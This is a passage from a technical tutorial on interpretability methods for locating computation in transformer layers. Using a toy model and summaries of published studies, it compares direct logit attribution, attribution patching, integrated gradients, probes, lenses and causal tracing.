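In the four-layer example there is no normalisation and the score depends only on x1, so the shares are 0, 0, 3 and 1. Layer 1's share is 0 because layers 3 and 4 get the credit for moving its sign to x1. Direct logit attribution therefore shows which layers write the answer, but not which layers supply the information.

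Counting the components with large shares may also overstate how many the task needs. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) compares circuits in transformers trained on symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits some data. Circuits chosen by direct logit attribution had substantially more components than those found by patching, and there was no principled cutoff for choosing them. One possible reason for the larger circuits is that two components that cancel each other can both have large shares.

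### What the fixed scale hides

The shares add up only because we hold σ at its value from the actual run. To see what fixing σ can hide, suppose the toy model ended with an RMSNorm whose gains are all 1. The final vector is (4, 2, 1), so σ is √7 ≈ 2.65 and the score is 4/2.65 ≈ 1.51.

| Layer | Share with σ fixed | Direct effect with σ recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.04 |
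| 3 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Sum | 1.51 | 0.72 |

Layers 1 and 2 make the vector longer without pointing it towards the answer, so they lower the score slightly. Removing layer 3 or 4 lowers the score by less than that layer's share, because σ shrinks too. Recomputing σ after each removal gives each layer's true direct effect, but these effects no longer sum to the score.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 stretches of ordinary text. On average, a head's share differed from its true direct effect by 49% of the typical effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). They also fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing the divisor in each normalisation, one at a time, with a constant. This necessarily reduced the error to zero, and it made the models' predictions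 only slightly worse.

An error of that size does not necessarily change the overall conclusion. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares projections onto the logits with direct effects measured by patching on a task about years. For individual neurons in one MLP, the two methods' results differed only in magnitude.

### Multiplying activations by gradients

To give layer 1 credit for what later layers do with its output, researchers can use the gradient of the score. The gradient measures how much the score would change if each entry of the layer's output changed very slightly and all later layers responded. Multiplying it by the output estimates the drop from zeroing the layer:

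estimated drop(l) = o(l) · ∂score/∂o(l)

Attribution patching does the same for a contrast pair. If o′(l) is the layer's output on the other prompt, then

estimated change(l) = [o′(l) − o(l)] · ∂score/∂o(l)

Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for every layer, head and neuron at once. Exact patching needs a separate run for each component.

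In the toy model, each unit that layer 1 adds to x2 makes layer 3 add 1.5 to x1. Layer 4 subtracts a third of that, leaving 1, and adds another 1 directly from x2. The gradient for layer 1 is therefore 2, and multiplying it by the layer's output of 2 gives an estimate of 4. For layer 3, the gradient is 2/3 and the output is 3, so the estimate is 2. The estimates for layers 1 to 4 are 4, 0, 2 and 1, which match the ablation drops because every step in the example is linear.

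These estimates also sum to 7, so gradient attribution doesn't divide the score among the layers. It approximates total effects and, like ablation, counts a path once for every layer on it.

### When the gradient misses an effect

Suppose layer 3 instead clips x2 to between −1 and 1 and adds 3 times the result. When x2 is 2, the clipped value is 1, so layer 3 still adds 3 and the score is still 4. Removing layer 1 still lowers the score by 4. But a small change in x2 no longer affects layer 3's output, because the clipped value stays at 1. The gradient therefore includes only the effect through layer 4, and the estimate for layer 1 falls to 2.

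Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a path. For a layer's output and a baseline b,

IG(l) = [o(l) − b] · ∫ g(α) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

where g(α) is the gradient of the score when the layer's output is b + α[o(l) − b]. On the path from zero, the gradient for layer 1 is 3 until x2 reaches 1 and 1 after that. The average is 2, and multiplying by the output of 2 gives 4.

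| Method, with the clipped layer 3 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient at the actual output | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient at zero | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In practice, researchers approximate the integral by averaging over a few points. With five evenly spaced points, the last at the actual output, the estimate for layer 1 is 3.6.

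Even without averaging, the result depends on where the gradient is taken, since one end of the path gives 2 and the other gives 6. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), ordinary attribution patching computes the gradient on the original prompt, while a common integrated-gradients variant, run with a single step, computes it on the counterfactual prompt.

When only one layer's output varies along the path, the integral is exactly the change in score from swapping that output for the baseline. A single ablation run gives the same number, so integrating is unnecessary for one whole layer. Integration is useful when one path can score many components. A popular version moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other and collects gradients for every component at each step. Mueller and colleagues use five steps, which takes about five times as much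 compute as attribution patching. Moving each layer's activations separately multiplies the compute again by the number of layers.

Scaling all the layers together also divides the score properly. In the original, unclipped example, suppose we multiply every layer's output by a factor, raise all the factors together from 0 to 1, and let later layers respond. Integrating the gradient for each factor gives the layers 2.17, 0, 1.17 and 0.67, which sum to 4. This splits each path's contribution equally among the layers on it, so layer 1 gets 3/2 + 2/2 − 1/3. In this example, the result also equals the Shapley value from game theory, which averages over every order in which the layers could be removed and so gives no order priority. The drawback is that the calculation depends on runs in which every layer's output is scaled down, and no real prompt produces those.

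### Choosing a baseline

Integrated gradients divide the difference between the actual score and the score at the baseline among the layers, so the total to be divided depends on the baseline. In the unclipped toy model, layer 1 gets 4 if the baseline is zero. It gets 8 if the baseline is its output on a prompt with the opposite sign, because the score then goes from −4 to 4. If the baseline is layer 1's mean output, which is 1 when s is +1 on 75% of prompts, the layer gets 2 when s is +1 and 6 when s is −1, though it does the same thing in both cases.

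Choosing a baseline involves much the same trade-offs as choosing a replacement value for ablation. For a layer map built on contrast pairs, the other prompt in the pair is the natural baseline, because the results can then be checked against patching.

Zero is a particularly poor baseline for the whole final residual vector. Normalisation undoes any overall shrinking, so the prediction stays nearly constant along the path until the vector is almost zero. A handful of sample points would miss the short final stretch where the prediction changes.

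### IG-Lens and shares of a probability

Direct logit attribution divides a logit among the layers, but people often want to know which layers produced the answer's probability. Softmax isn't linear, so the logit shares don't convert into probability shares. In *IG-Lens*, Nguyen (2026) claims to be the first to divide a probability exactly across layers.

The method draws a path through the residual vectors in order, from a baseline to the first chosen layer, then to the next, and so on to the last. At each point it reads the answer's probability as the logit lens does. A layer's share is the integral of the gradient along the stretch that ends at that layer, which is simply the difference between the probabilities at the two ends:

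share(l) = p(l) − p(l−1)

When the shares are added up, every intermediate probability appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the two ends remain:

sum of shares = p(final) − p(baseline)

This sum telescopes. Since p(l) is the logit lens's probability at layer l, IG-Lens amounts to subtracting the previous layer's logit lens reading from each layer's own. In the toy model, with the starting vector as the baseline, the shares for layers 1 to 4 are 0, 0, 45.3 and 2.9 percentage points. Layer 4 supplies a quarter of the logit difference but only about 6% of the rise in probability, because the probability was already high before layer 4 ran.

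Nguyen tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, and confirmed that the shares sum almost exactly to the total change, whether each stretch had 4 steps or 64. This result was guaranteed because the intermediate probabilities cancel, so the sum would still match the total change even if unrelated vectors replaced the intermediate ones.

The only worked example is the question "What is the capital of Vietnam?" and its one-sentence answer. The tokenizer splits "Hanoi" into two tokens, and layer 16 alone has a share of 0.59 for the second. For the word "capital", layer 12 has a share of 0.96. But the baseline, the average vector over the token positions, comes immediately before layer 12 on the path, so this share covers everything up to that layer, and the first three-quarters of the network appear as a single block.

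The shares give no more causal information than the logit lens does. A poor lens reading produces a poor share, and a layer such as layer 1 of the toy model still gets a share of zero. Nguyen acknowledges that the method ignores what later layers do with a layer's output, and proposes testing whether removing the layers it highlights hurts the answer most, but doesn't run that test. Nguyen also mistakenly recommends direct logit attribution for measuring a layer's total causal effect, though it leaves out later layers' responses too. Measuring the total effect requires ablation or patching.

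### How closely gradients match patching

Early results were discouraging. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that attribution patching explained only 27% of the variance in exact patching effects for connections between components, and that its estimates were typically about double the exact effects. In one outlier, the score changed quickly at the start of the path and more slowly later, so the initial gradient overestimated the whole effect.

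Attribution patching matches exact patching worse for some components than for others. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the estimates were useless. Their own method, relevance patching, reached 0.956 with the same amount of computation. It treats some non-linear parts of the network, including the attention weights and the normalisation scale, as constants during the backward pass. It also replaces the local slope of an activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. In the clipped example, that ratio is 1/2 where the slope is 0, so relevance patching restores layer 1's full credit of 4.

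Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give the broadest set of direct comparisons. They took the five components with the largest exact effects and measured the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the range of exact effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the error of attribution patching ran from 7% to 69%. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Second-order correction, 5 steps |
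|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | too expensive | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 63.9% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | too expensive | 48.7% |

The last column shows Zhang and Wang's own method. It adds a term for how the gradient itself changes along the path:

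corrected change = estimated change + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. The five-step version applies this to five shorter stretches. On the name task, both refinements remove most of the error, but on factual prompts they hardly help.

I find the factual results hard to explain. The integrated-gradients baseline follows a separate path for each head, so it should approach the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows, and an error of 64% after ten steps is very large. Perhaps the score changes abruptly somewhere on the path, or the two measurements differ in some detail. The factual prompts also used a random token at a fixed position as the contrast, so the errors may differ for carefully matched pairs.

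Zhang and Wang trace most of the error in attribution patching to how the rest of the network responds, rather than to the curvature of the component being patched. Corrections based on a neuron's own activation function made the estimates far worse. Normalisation is probably not the main cause either, because Baroni and colleagues found that removing it from GPT-2 did not significantly improve attribution patching.

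They also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate, and treat a high ratio as a warning that the estimate may be wrong. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The warning can fail when a layer is fully saturated. In the clipped example, the second derivative at the actual output is zero, so the score of 2 gets no correction and no flag, even though five steps would raise it to 3.6.

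Attribution patching is better at producing a shortlist than at measuring effects. On the name task in GPT-2, its top 20 heads included 19 of the 20 that exact patching ranked highest. But it can badly misrank individual heads. Exact patching ranked one head that detects repeated names seventh, while attribution patching ranked it 27th and underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

### Results from circuit benchmarks

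The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues asks a different question, which is whether the components a method ranks highest can reproduce the model's behaviour together. It builds circuits of increasing size from each ranking, replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a counterfactual prompt, and computes

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is a logit difference. The circuit–model distance is the average gap between this value and 1 across circuit sizes, so 0 is best. On the indirect-object task, the results were:

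| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients (inputs), connections | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
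| Integrated gradients, components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

A low distance doesn't mean the individual estimates are accurate. Exact patching did much worse than its approximation in Qwen, possibly because it was too slow to run on as many examples. It also measures each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many are removed at once. The poor results for whole components are partly due to the scoring, because including a component counts as including all of its outgoing connections. These results are not good evidence against maps of layers or sublayers.

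Integrated gradients have no consistent advantage on harder tasks. On difficult school science questions with Llama-3.1 8B, attribution patching scored 0.18, while the two integrated-gradients variants scored 0.22 and 0.37. Rankings based on counterfactual prompts did better than those based on mean activations, but the benchmark's test also uses counterfactual prompts, which favours the counterfactual-based rankings.

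A 2025 competition on the same benchmark brought some improvement (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). One team noticed that some connections had positive scores on some samples of a task and negative scores on others. It used the bootstrap to filter these out and changed how it selected the remaining connections. Its circuits matched or slightly beat the standard methods on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B they scored 0.45, against 0.09 for plain attribution patching. On other tasks, gradients may not give a usable circuit. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close nested parentheses, switched to exact patching after attribution patching did not produce reasonably faithful circuits in preliminary runs.

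Another option is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the estimates of the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the estimation errors for many neurons have the same sign. They measured a small sample exactly, shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error, and used the remaining time to check the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using all the time to check the largest estimates.

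Errors also recurred from prompt to prompt. On factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in the estimated average effects of attention heads by 75–79%. But on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same approach raised the error by 52%, probably because the heads had been measured mostly on prompts where their estimated effects were large.

This reduction in compute matters most for neurons and heads. Exact patching of every sublayer in a 32-layer model at five positions takes only 320 runs per prompt pair, which is feasible for most open models. A layer map therefore usually needs gradient estimates only to decide which heads to examine next.

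## Combining the measurements when they disagree

The results of applying every method to the toy model fit in one table. The answer is the sign s, the template marker t doesn't affect it, and the full score is 4.

| Measurement | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for s, stream after the layer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe for s, the layer's own output | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
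| Probe for t, stream after the layer | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logit lens (logit difference) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Direct share of the score | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Drop when the layer's output is zero | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times output | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the answer broken by patching the output | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Direct attribution ranks layer 3 first and ablation ranks layer 1 first, although all the numbers are correct. We can explain this disagreement because we know what each layer computes. In a real model, each disagreement has several possible causes, and the most useful next experiment is one in which those causes would produce different results.

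### Four mismatches and how to resolve them

In the toy model, a probe recovers the sign s after layer 1, but the lens gives 0 until layer 3 because the sign is stored in x2, which the unembedding doesn't read. In a real model, the layer might hold only the information needed to compute the answer, which the probe then computes itself, or it might hold something that correlates with the answer in the training prompts. Differences in scale or offset might also distort the lens's output. Testing the probe on new templates and problems exposes accidental correlations, and using a tuned lens corrects for scale and offset.

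Researchers can separate the answer from the operands by averaging the layer's vectors over problems with the same answer but different operands, such as 7 × 24, 8 × 21 and 12 × 14. They then patch the average into a problem with a different answer. Averaging weakens the information about the operands and keeps what the problems share, so if the model now writes 168, the layer probably held the answer in a form that later layers can use.

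Layer 1 also has a drop of 4 but no direct share. In the toy model, the drop occurs because later layers use the sign. In a real model, it might instead come from losing a constant, and it would then disappear under mean ablation. If the drop remains, the next step is to subtract the layer's output from the input of one later layer at a time. In the toy model, subtracting layer 1's output from the input of layer 3 alone lowers the score to 2, and so does subtracting it from the input of layer 4 alone, so both layers use it.

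In the toy model, layer 3 has a direct share of 3, but removing it causes a drop of only 2. Either later layers change their output when it is removed, or the final normalisation rescales what is left. To tell these apart, researchers can remove the layer, hold the final normalisation's divisor at its original value, and recompute every later layer's direct share. Here layer 4's share rises from 1 to 2, which explains the whole gap. If no later share had changed, normalisation would be the explanation. A map should report both a layer's direct share and the effect of removing it.

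Finally, t is perfectly readable after layer 2, but removing layer 2 doesn't change the score. The model may not use t, or it may use t for something the score doesn't measure, such as whether to end the answer with a full stop. It may also keep a second copy of t elsewhere. Comparing the whole output distribution with and without the layer, at the answer and at the tokens after it, tests for an unscored use. Deleting t from every layer and position at once tests for a second copy. If neither test shows an effect, the model doesn't need t on these prompts, though it may on others.

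### How independent the methods are

Agreement between two methods is good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Direct attribution and the logit lens could not have disagreed on the toy model, because adding up the direct shares layer by layer gives 0, 0, 3 and 4, the same values as the lens row. In a model with normalisation the match is only approximate, but both methods still depend on the same unembedding and miss anything represented in a different basis.

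Patching and gradient attribution use the same prompt pairs and the same score, so a flawed pair can affect both. For example, the answers to 23 × 17 (391) and 23 × 47 (1,081) differ in number of digits as well as value. With this pair, both methods may pick out layers that track the length of the answer, and their agreement would not reveal the flaw.

Sometimes the two methods compute the same quantity. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) first used plain gradients to predict the effect of ablating each component. These estimates were unreliable, so the study switched to integrated gradients with the mean as the baseline, which by definition match mean ablation apart from approximation error. A high correlation between the two therefore shows that the approximation is accurate, as the paper acknowledges, but adds no evidence about the mechanism.

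The lenses are closely related too. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses the logit lens to judge whether a model already favours the right answer at each step of its written reasoning. A tuned lens fitted on 30 examples agreed with it in 99.2–100% of cases across four combinations of model and benchmark, which the paper takes as confirmation that the logit lens is unbiased. But at middle layers, the logit lens agreed only 75.6% of the time with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a separate prompt and has the model put it into words. In nearly all the disagreements, only Patchscopes found the right answer.

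The lower figure is more informative because Patchscopes doesn't read the activation straight through the unembedding. But that figure doesn't prove that the lens was wrong. Agreement was no better at the final layers (74.7%), where the lens should nearly match the model's own output, so some of the gap may come from computation that Patchscopes adds.

A related method can still rule out a specific artefact. In five Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the logit lens settled on its final prediction at a later layer for rare tokens than for common ones. The delay was seven layers in the largest model. If a mismatch between the layers' coordinates had caused it, a tuned lens should have removed it. With the tuned lens, the delay remained in all five models, at 0.73 to 1.25 times its size under the logit lens.

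Probes are more informative when paired with interventions, because a probe can read a property that doesn't affect the output. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) uses probes to build patches for a model that predicts placements on a board. At each of eight layers, the patches changed the model's top prediction in 95–99.7% of runs. The new prediction was a valid placement in 60–76% of runs, so the patches did more than scramble the output. This is fairly good evidence that the model uses what the probes found, although a random change of the same size would be a useful comparison. But it doesn't show much about how the layers' roles differ, since the patches worked at all of them.

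### Multiplication in Qwen 2.5 7B

A 2026 exchange between two researchers shows how three methods can locate the same computation in three different layers. It began with an attempt to explain how Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, solves problems such as 7 × 24 = 168. Qwen writes each digit as a separate token, so answering 168 takes three predictions.

The first researcher used a natural-language autoencoder, a tool from Anthropic made of two trained copies of the model. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. A trained pair was available for layer 20 of Qwen. When the model was about to write the 1 of 168, the description contained the calculation 9 × 12 = 108. For the 6 it contained 2 × 8 = 16, and for the 8 it contained 12 × 14 = 168. Across the problems tested, the substitute calculation had the right digit in the right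 place 90.5% of the time, compared with 15% after shuffling.

This seemed to show that Qwen had worked out each digit by layer 20, but the logit lens gave the next digit a very low probability at that layer. Also, when the researcher changed the digit in the description, rebuilt the activation from the edited description and inserted it into Qwen, the model wrote the new digit in only about 5% of cases.

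The describing copy is a full language model, so it might have been finishing the arithmetic itself. To test this, the researcher examined 137 predictions where Qwen wrote a wrong digit. The description pointed to the same wrong digit in 88 of them (64%) and to the correct digit in only one, so the describing copy wasn't solving the problems correctly on its own. But the researcher conceded that it began as a copy of Qwen and might make the same mistakes.

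An interpretability researcher at Anthropic replied with a patching experiment. The researcher recorded a large table of residual vectors at the equals sign and the answer digits, on prompts with the answer written out, and patched summaries of these vectors into other prompts. In one version, the researcher patched the vectors for a given three-digit answer into the matching positions. Patching at layer 20 almost never made the model write the patched-in answer. The probability of that answer rose over layers 22 to 24, with the exact layers depending on the operand, the digit and the version of the patch, and it had levelled off by layer 24 in every case. The logit lens output had barely started to change by layer 24.

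The first researcher then trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the digit. At layer 20, the probe's top guess was right 50.8% of the time, and the correct digit was among its top three guesses in 90% of cases. It did about as well at layer 5, where the Anthropic researcher doubted that Qwen had computed anything yet. The probe's accuracy is therefore more likely to come from information about the operands that attention had already carried to the answer position than from a half-finished computation. Knowing that one operand is even, for example, rules out half the possible last digits.

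The three methods disagree about when "the answer" appears, but they are compatible if each measures something different:

| Layers | Working interpretation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 5 | Information that helps to predict the digit reaches the answer positions | Probe accuracy similar to that at layer 20 |
| About 6–20 | Unknown | Little net change in the probe; patches at layer 20 have almost no effect |
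| About 21–24 | The answer takes a form that determines what the model writes | Patches start to work and level off |
| After 24 | The answer moves into output form | The lens, which has barely moved at layer 24, must reach the model's prediction by the end |

The boundary at layer 20 is less certain than it looks because later layers can still read the operands from earlier tokens, so they might overwrite a patched answer with a newly computed one. Repeating the patch while blocking attention to the operands would test this. If the patched answer then appeared, layer 20 must have held a usable answer. A classifier trained directly on the operands would show how much of the 50.8% comes from guessing. Scoring each digit separately would also help, since the first and last digits are easier to guess than the middle one.

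A tuned lens could show whether the answer at layer 24 is just represented in different coordinates, as the reply suggested. The exchange was informal and covered only one model, so it is better evidence for the order of the steps than for the exact layers where they happen.

### Accurate probes with opposite results

Two models can have equally good probes and respond very differently to an intervention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on text and images to see whether they use image-related representations on problems stated only in words. They took the difference between a model's average text vector and its average image vector, scaled it to unit length, and removed some or all of it from the stream:

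h ← h − α(h · v)v

where v is the resulting direction and α = 1 removes it completely. They compared 250 navigation problems, which ask whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with 250 problems in Boolean logic. Their measure of selectivity is the change in accuracy on logic minus the change on navigation, so a positive value means that navigation suffered more.

| | Chameleon-7B, layer 5 | BAGEL, image-understanding path |
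|---|---|---|
| Probe on the full vector, navigation or logic | 100% | at least 99.9% |
| Probe on direction v alone | 100% | 73% |
| Selectivity of removing v | +33.2 points | −7.3 points at α = 0.3; −10.9 at α = 0.5 |

In Chameleon, navigation accuracy fell by 27.6 points and logic accuracy rose by 5.6. Neither of BAGEL's results was statistically significant. The full probe did not help predict these results, because it reached 100% at every layer of Chameleon. A probe can distinguish the two tasks by vocabulary alone, since they use different words, such as "left" and "True".

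Zhang and colleagues trained probes on navigation problems only, to predict whether the endpoint lay ahead of the start or behind it. Accuracy was 84% in Chameleon and 83% in BAGEL, against 67% for always guessing the more common answer, so both models hold information about the endpoint. In most of the other models, the probes were most accurate at layer 0, which is far too early for the model to have followed the route. A probe might achieve much of this accuracy by adding up forward and backward steps.

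On Chameleon, selectivity was 15.2 points when Zhang and colleagues removed v from the first eight layers. As a check, removing random directions that took away as much of each vector gave −1.9 on average. Another run with the same eight layers gave 32.0, so the size of the effect depends on the protocol, but the difference from random directions is convincing.

BAGEL may use the spatial information in a form that is mixed with information other tasks need, so its result doesn't show that the model ignores it. In the understanding path, v nearly coincides with the direction in which the text–image difference varies most, so removing it disturbs many things at once. Removing 16 directions lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 on the controls. In BAGEL's separate path for generating images, removing that path's own direction gave a selectivity of +16.8 points.

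The direction that best separates two tasks may not be the one that has a strong effect when removed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a direction with a strong effect when removed separated navigation from logic only 54% of the time, while random directions averaged 82.5%.

### An early probe in TabPFN

TabPFN is a transformer that predicts missing values in tables of numbers. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave it data that followed simple formulas, such as z = a × b + c. A linear probe could read the answer z from layer 5 with high accuracy, but the logit lens predictions settled on z only around layer 8. They suggest that the model solves simple problems early and then keeps processing them for several layers before producing the output.

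Another of their experiments suggests instead that the probe for z may be doing the final addition itself. At the answer token, probes could also read a, b, c and the product a × b from layer 5 onwards. For the purely linear formulas in the study, the probe for z needs only the inputs.

One way to decide between these accounts is to probe for a × b − c, which TabPFN doesn't need to compute. If a probe can read it at layer 5 as well as it reads a × b + c, the early probe result doesn't show when the model adds. Gupta and colleagues ran no interventions, so their results don't show which layer did the addition. They support only the conclusion that the inputs have reached the answer token by layer 5 and the answer is in output form by about layer 8.

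### Predicting errors in written reasoning

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests how Gemma-2-9B-IT responds to a mistake in its written reasoning. The experiment altered one step in a correct chain of the model's reasoning, cut off everything after it, and had the model continue. The model either ignored the mistake, openly corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer.

Probes could predict which of the three outcomes would happen. The best probe, a small neural network at layer 23 of 42, was 75.3% accurate, about 8 points better than always choosing the most common outcome. The logit lens showed practically no difference between ignoring a mistake and following it (an average gap of 0.017 logits). That isn't surprising, because no single token stands for "about to follow the error".

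Interventions mostly failed as well. At layer 21, adding the probe's direction for following errors didn't change the behaviour at any strength across 11,556 generated continuations, and random directions did no better. Using eight directions at the highest strength changed the behaviour in 14 of the 57 cases where the model had followed the error (24.6%, 95% interval 15% to 37%).

The probes may be detecting how hard a question is. The model followed the mistake in 3.9% of cases on easy arithmetic and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, so a probe that detects hard questions could predict the behaviour without finding anything that controls it. A small check against human labels fits this explanation. A probe for ignored mistakes beat the trivial guess by 21 points on general-knowledge questions, but tied with it on easy arithmetic and was 6 points worse than it on the hard tasks. A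 better test would train and test the probe within a single subject, on questions of similar difficulty.

The labels had already caused a larger error. The first labels came from simple keyword rules, and the three-way probe scored 99.9% on them. When a language model relabelled the same cases, accuracy fell to 75.0%. The keyword labels were partly correlated with the type of mistake the experimenters had inserted, so the probe could score well by recognising the inserted mistake.

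### Locating a fact and editing it

The best-known conflict of this kind is over where GPT models store facts. In 2022, researchers looked for the location using causal tracing, a form of denoising that corrupts the subject of a sentence with random noise. The effects were largest in early and middle MLP layers. The editing method ROME then changed facts by rewriting an MLP matrix in one of those layers, and its success seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

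*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this held for individual facts. The study traced 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly, then used ROME at various layers to replace each with a false one. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

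The edits scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little with other measures of success, other editing methods and GPT-2 XL. Hase and colleagues then made the editing task as similar to tracing as they could, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the true answer anyway. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance. They concluded that tracing shows where a running model carries a fact, not where a change to the weights can override it.

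Later work strengthened the case against using edits as evidence. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to pick the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that best separated true answers from false ones. Changing these heads with a standard steering method made the model more truthful, and changing random heads worked much less well, which seemed to confirm the location. But when they searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the one picked by the probes. Five of the 24 single heads they tried at random also worked about as well, and none of the five had a high probe score.

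An optimised edit can create a behaviour at a location that played no part in it before, so a successful edit shows only that the behaviour can be controlled from that location. However, Wang and Veitch found that the probe-chosen heads had a small advantage on multiple-choice scores. The difference between chosen and random heads under ordinary steering may also be evidence about the unedited model, though Wang and Veitch suspect it arose because the probes and the steering used the same activations.

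Localisation has helped editing in at least one newer study. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, tried to change a fact so that the model would also use it in multi-step questions. If an edit gives a country a new leader, for instance, the model should also change its answer about the leader's party. They used integrated gradients to find a circuit for each multi-step question and updated only the modules in it. On 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large, the results were:

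| Part of the model updated | Edited fact recalled | Multi-step questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| The located circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Everything | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| All MLPs | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Random connections, same number | 26.4% | 15.1% |

The random connections are a weak control, since they could barely store the fact. The comparisons with all MLPs and with the whole model are more convincing. These results don't contradict Hase and colleagues, who tested whether tracing a single fact predicts the best layer for changing it. Zhao and colleagues located the components on multi-step prompts and then tested multi-step questions, so they measured and edited the same behaviour.

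### A rule for assigning functions

A label such as "computes the product" claims more than any single measurement shows. It's safer to fix the conditions for using one before running the experiments. The following rule is strict enough for most layer maps:

1. Set a minimum effect size. For example, patching the layers' own outputs must change the score by at least 10% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, with the whole 95% interval above that line. The effect must also exceed that of random disturbances of the same size.
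2. Require two kinds of evidence, one showing that the information is there and one showing that the output depends on it. A lens reading and a direct share count as one kind, and so do patching and a gradient estimate.
3. Use the label to predict a new result, and test the prediction on held-out prompts.
4. Give a range of layers, no narrower than the bootstrap intervals support.
5. Mark everything else as unassigned.

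The 10% threshold is a convention, and a map with many small contributions may need a lower one. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results would defeat its purpose.

A good prediction could fail. For example, if layers 21–24 of Qwen produce the answer, patching in the vectors for 437 after layer 24 should make the model write 437 in templates not used to find that range, while the same patch after layer 18 should not. Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this type on Chameleon-30B. They found a direction using navigation and logic problems, then tried it on five other tasks. Selectivity was 6.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 12.4. The result narrowly passes because the interval excludes zero, but it would fail if the whole interval had to exceed a minimum effect size of even one point.

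Han and colleagues called the reasoning failures in Llama-3-8B "localised", because patching a single layer often fixed them, and those in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B "distributed" and "entangled". They expected localised failures to be the easiest to repair, and tested this with steering vectors, which fixed 12.2% of the failures in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. The result matches their expectation, but each label applied to only one model, so some other difference between the models could have produced it.

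An "unassigned" layer may still contribute to the task, so marking it as irrelevant could be wrong. Zhang and colleagues first estimated the text–image direction in Chameleon-30B without passing real images through the model, and removing it had no selective effect in any of 19 settings. When they estimated it again with real images, removing it in the middle layers gave a selectivity of 33.2 points.

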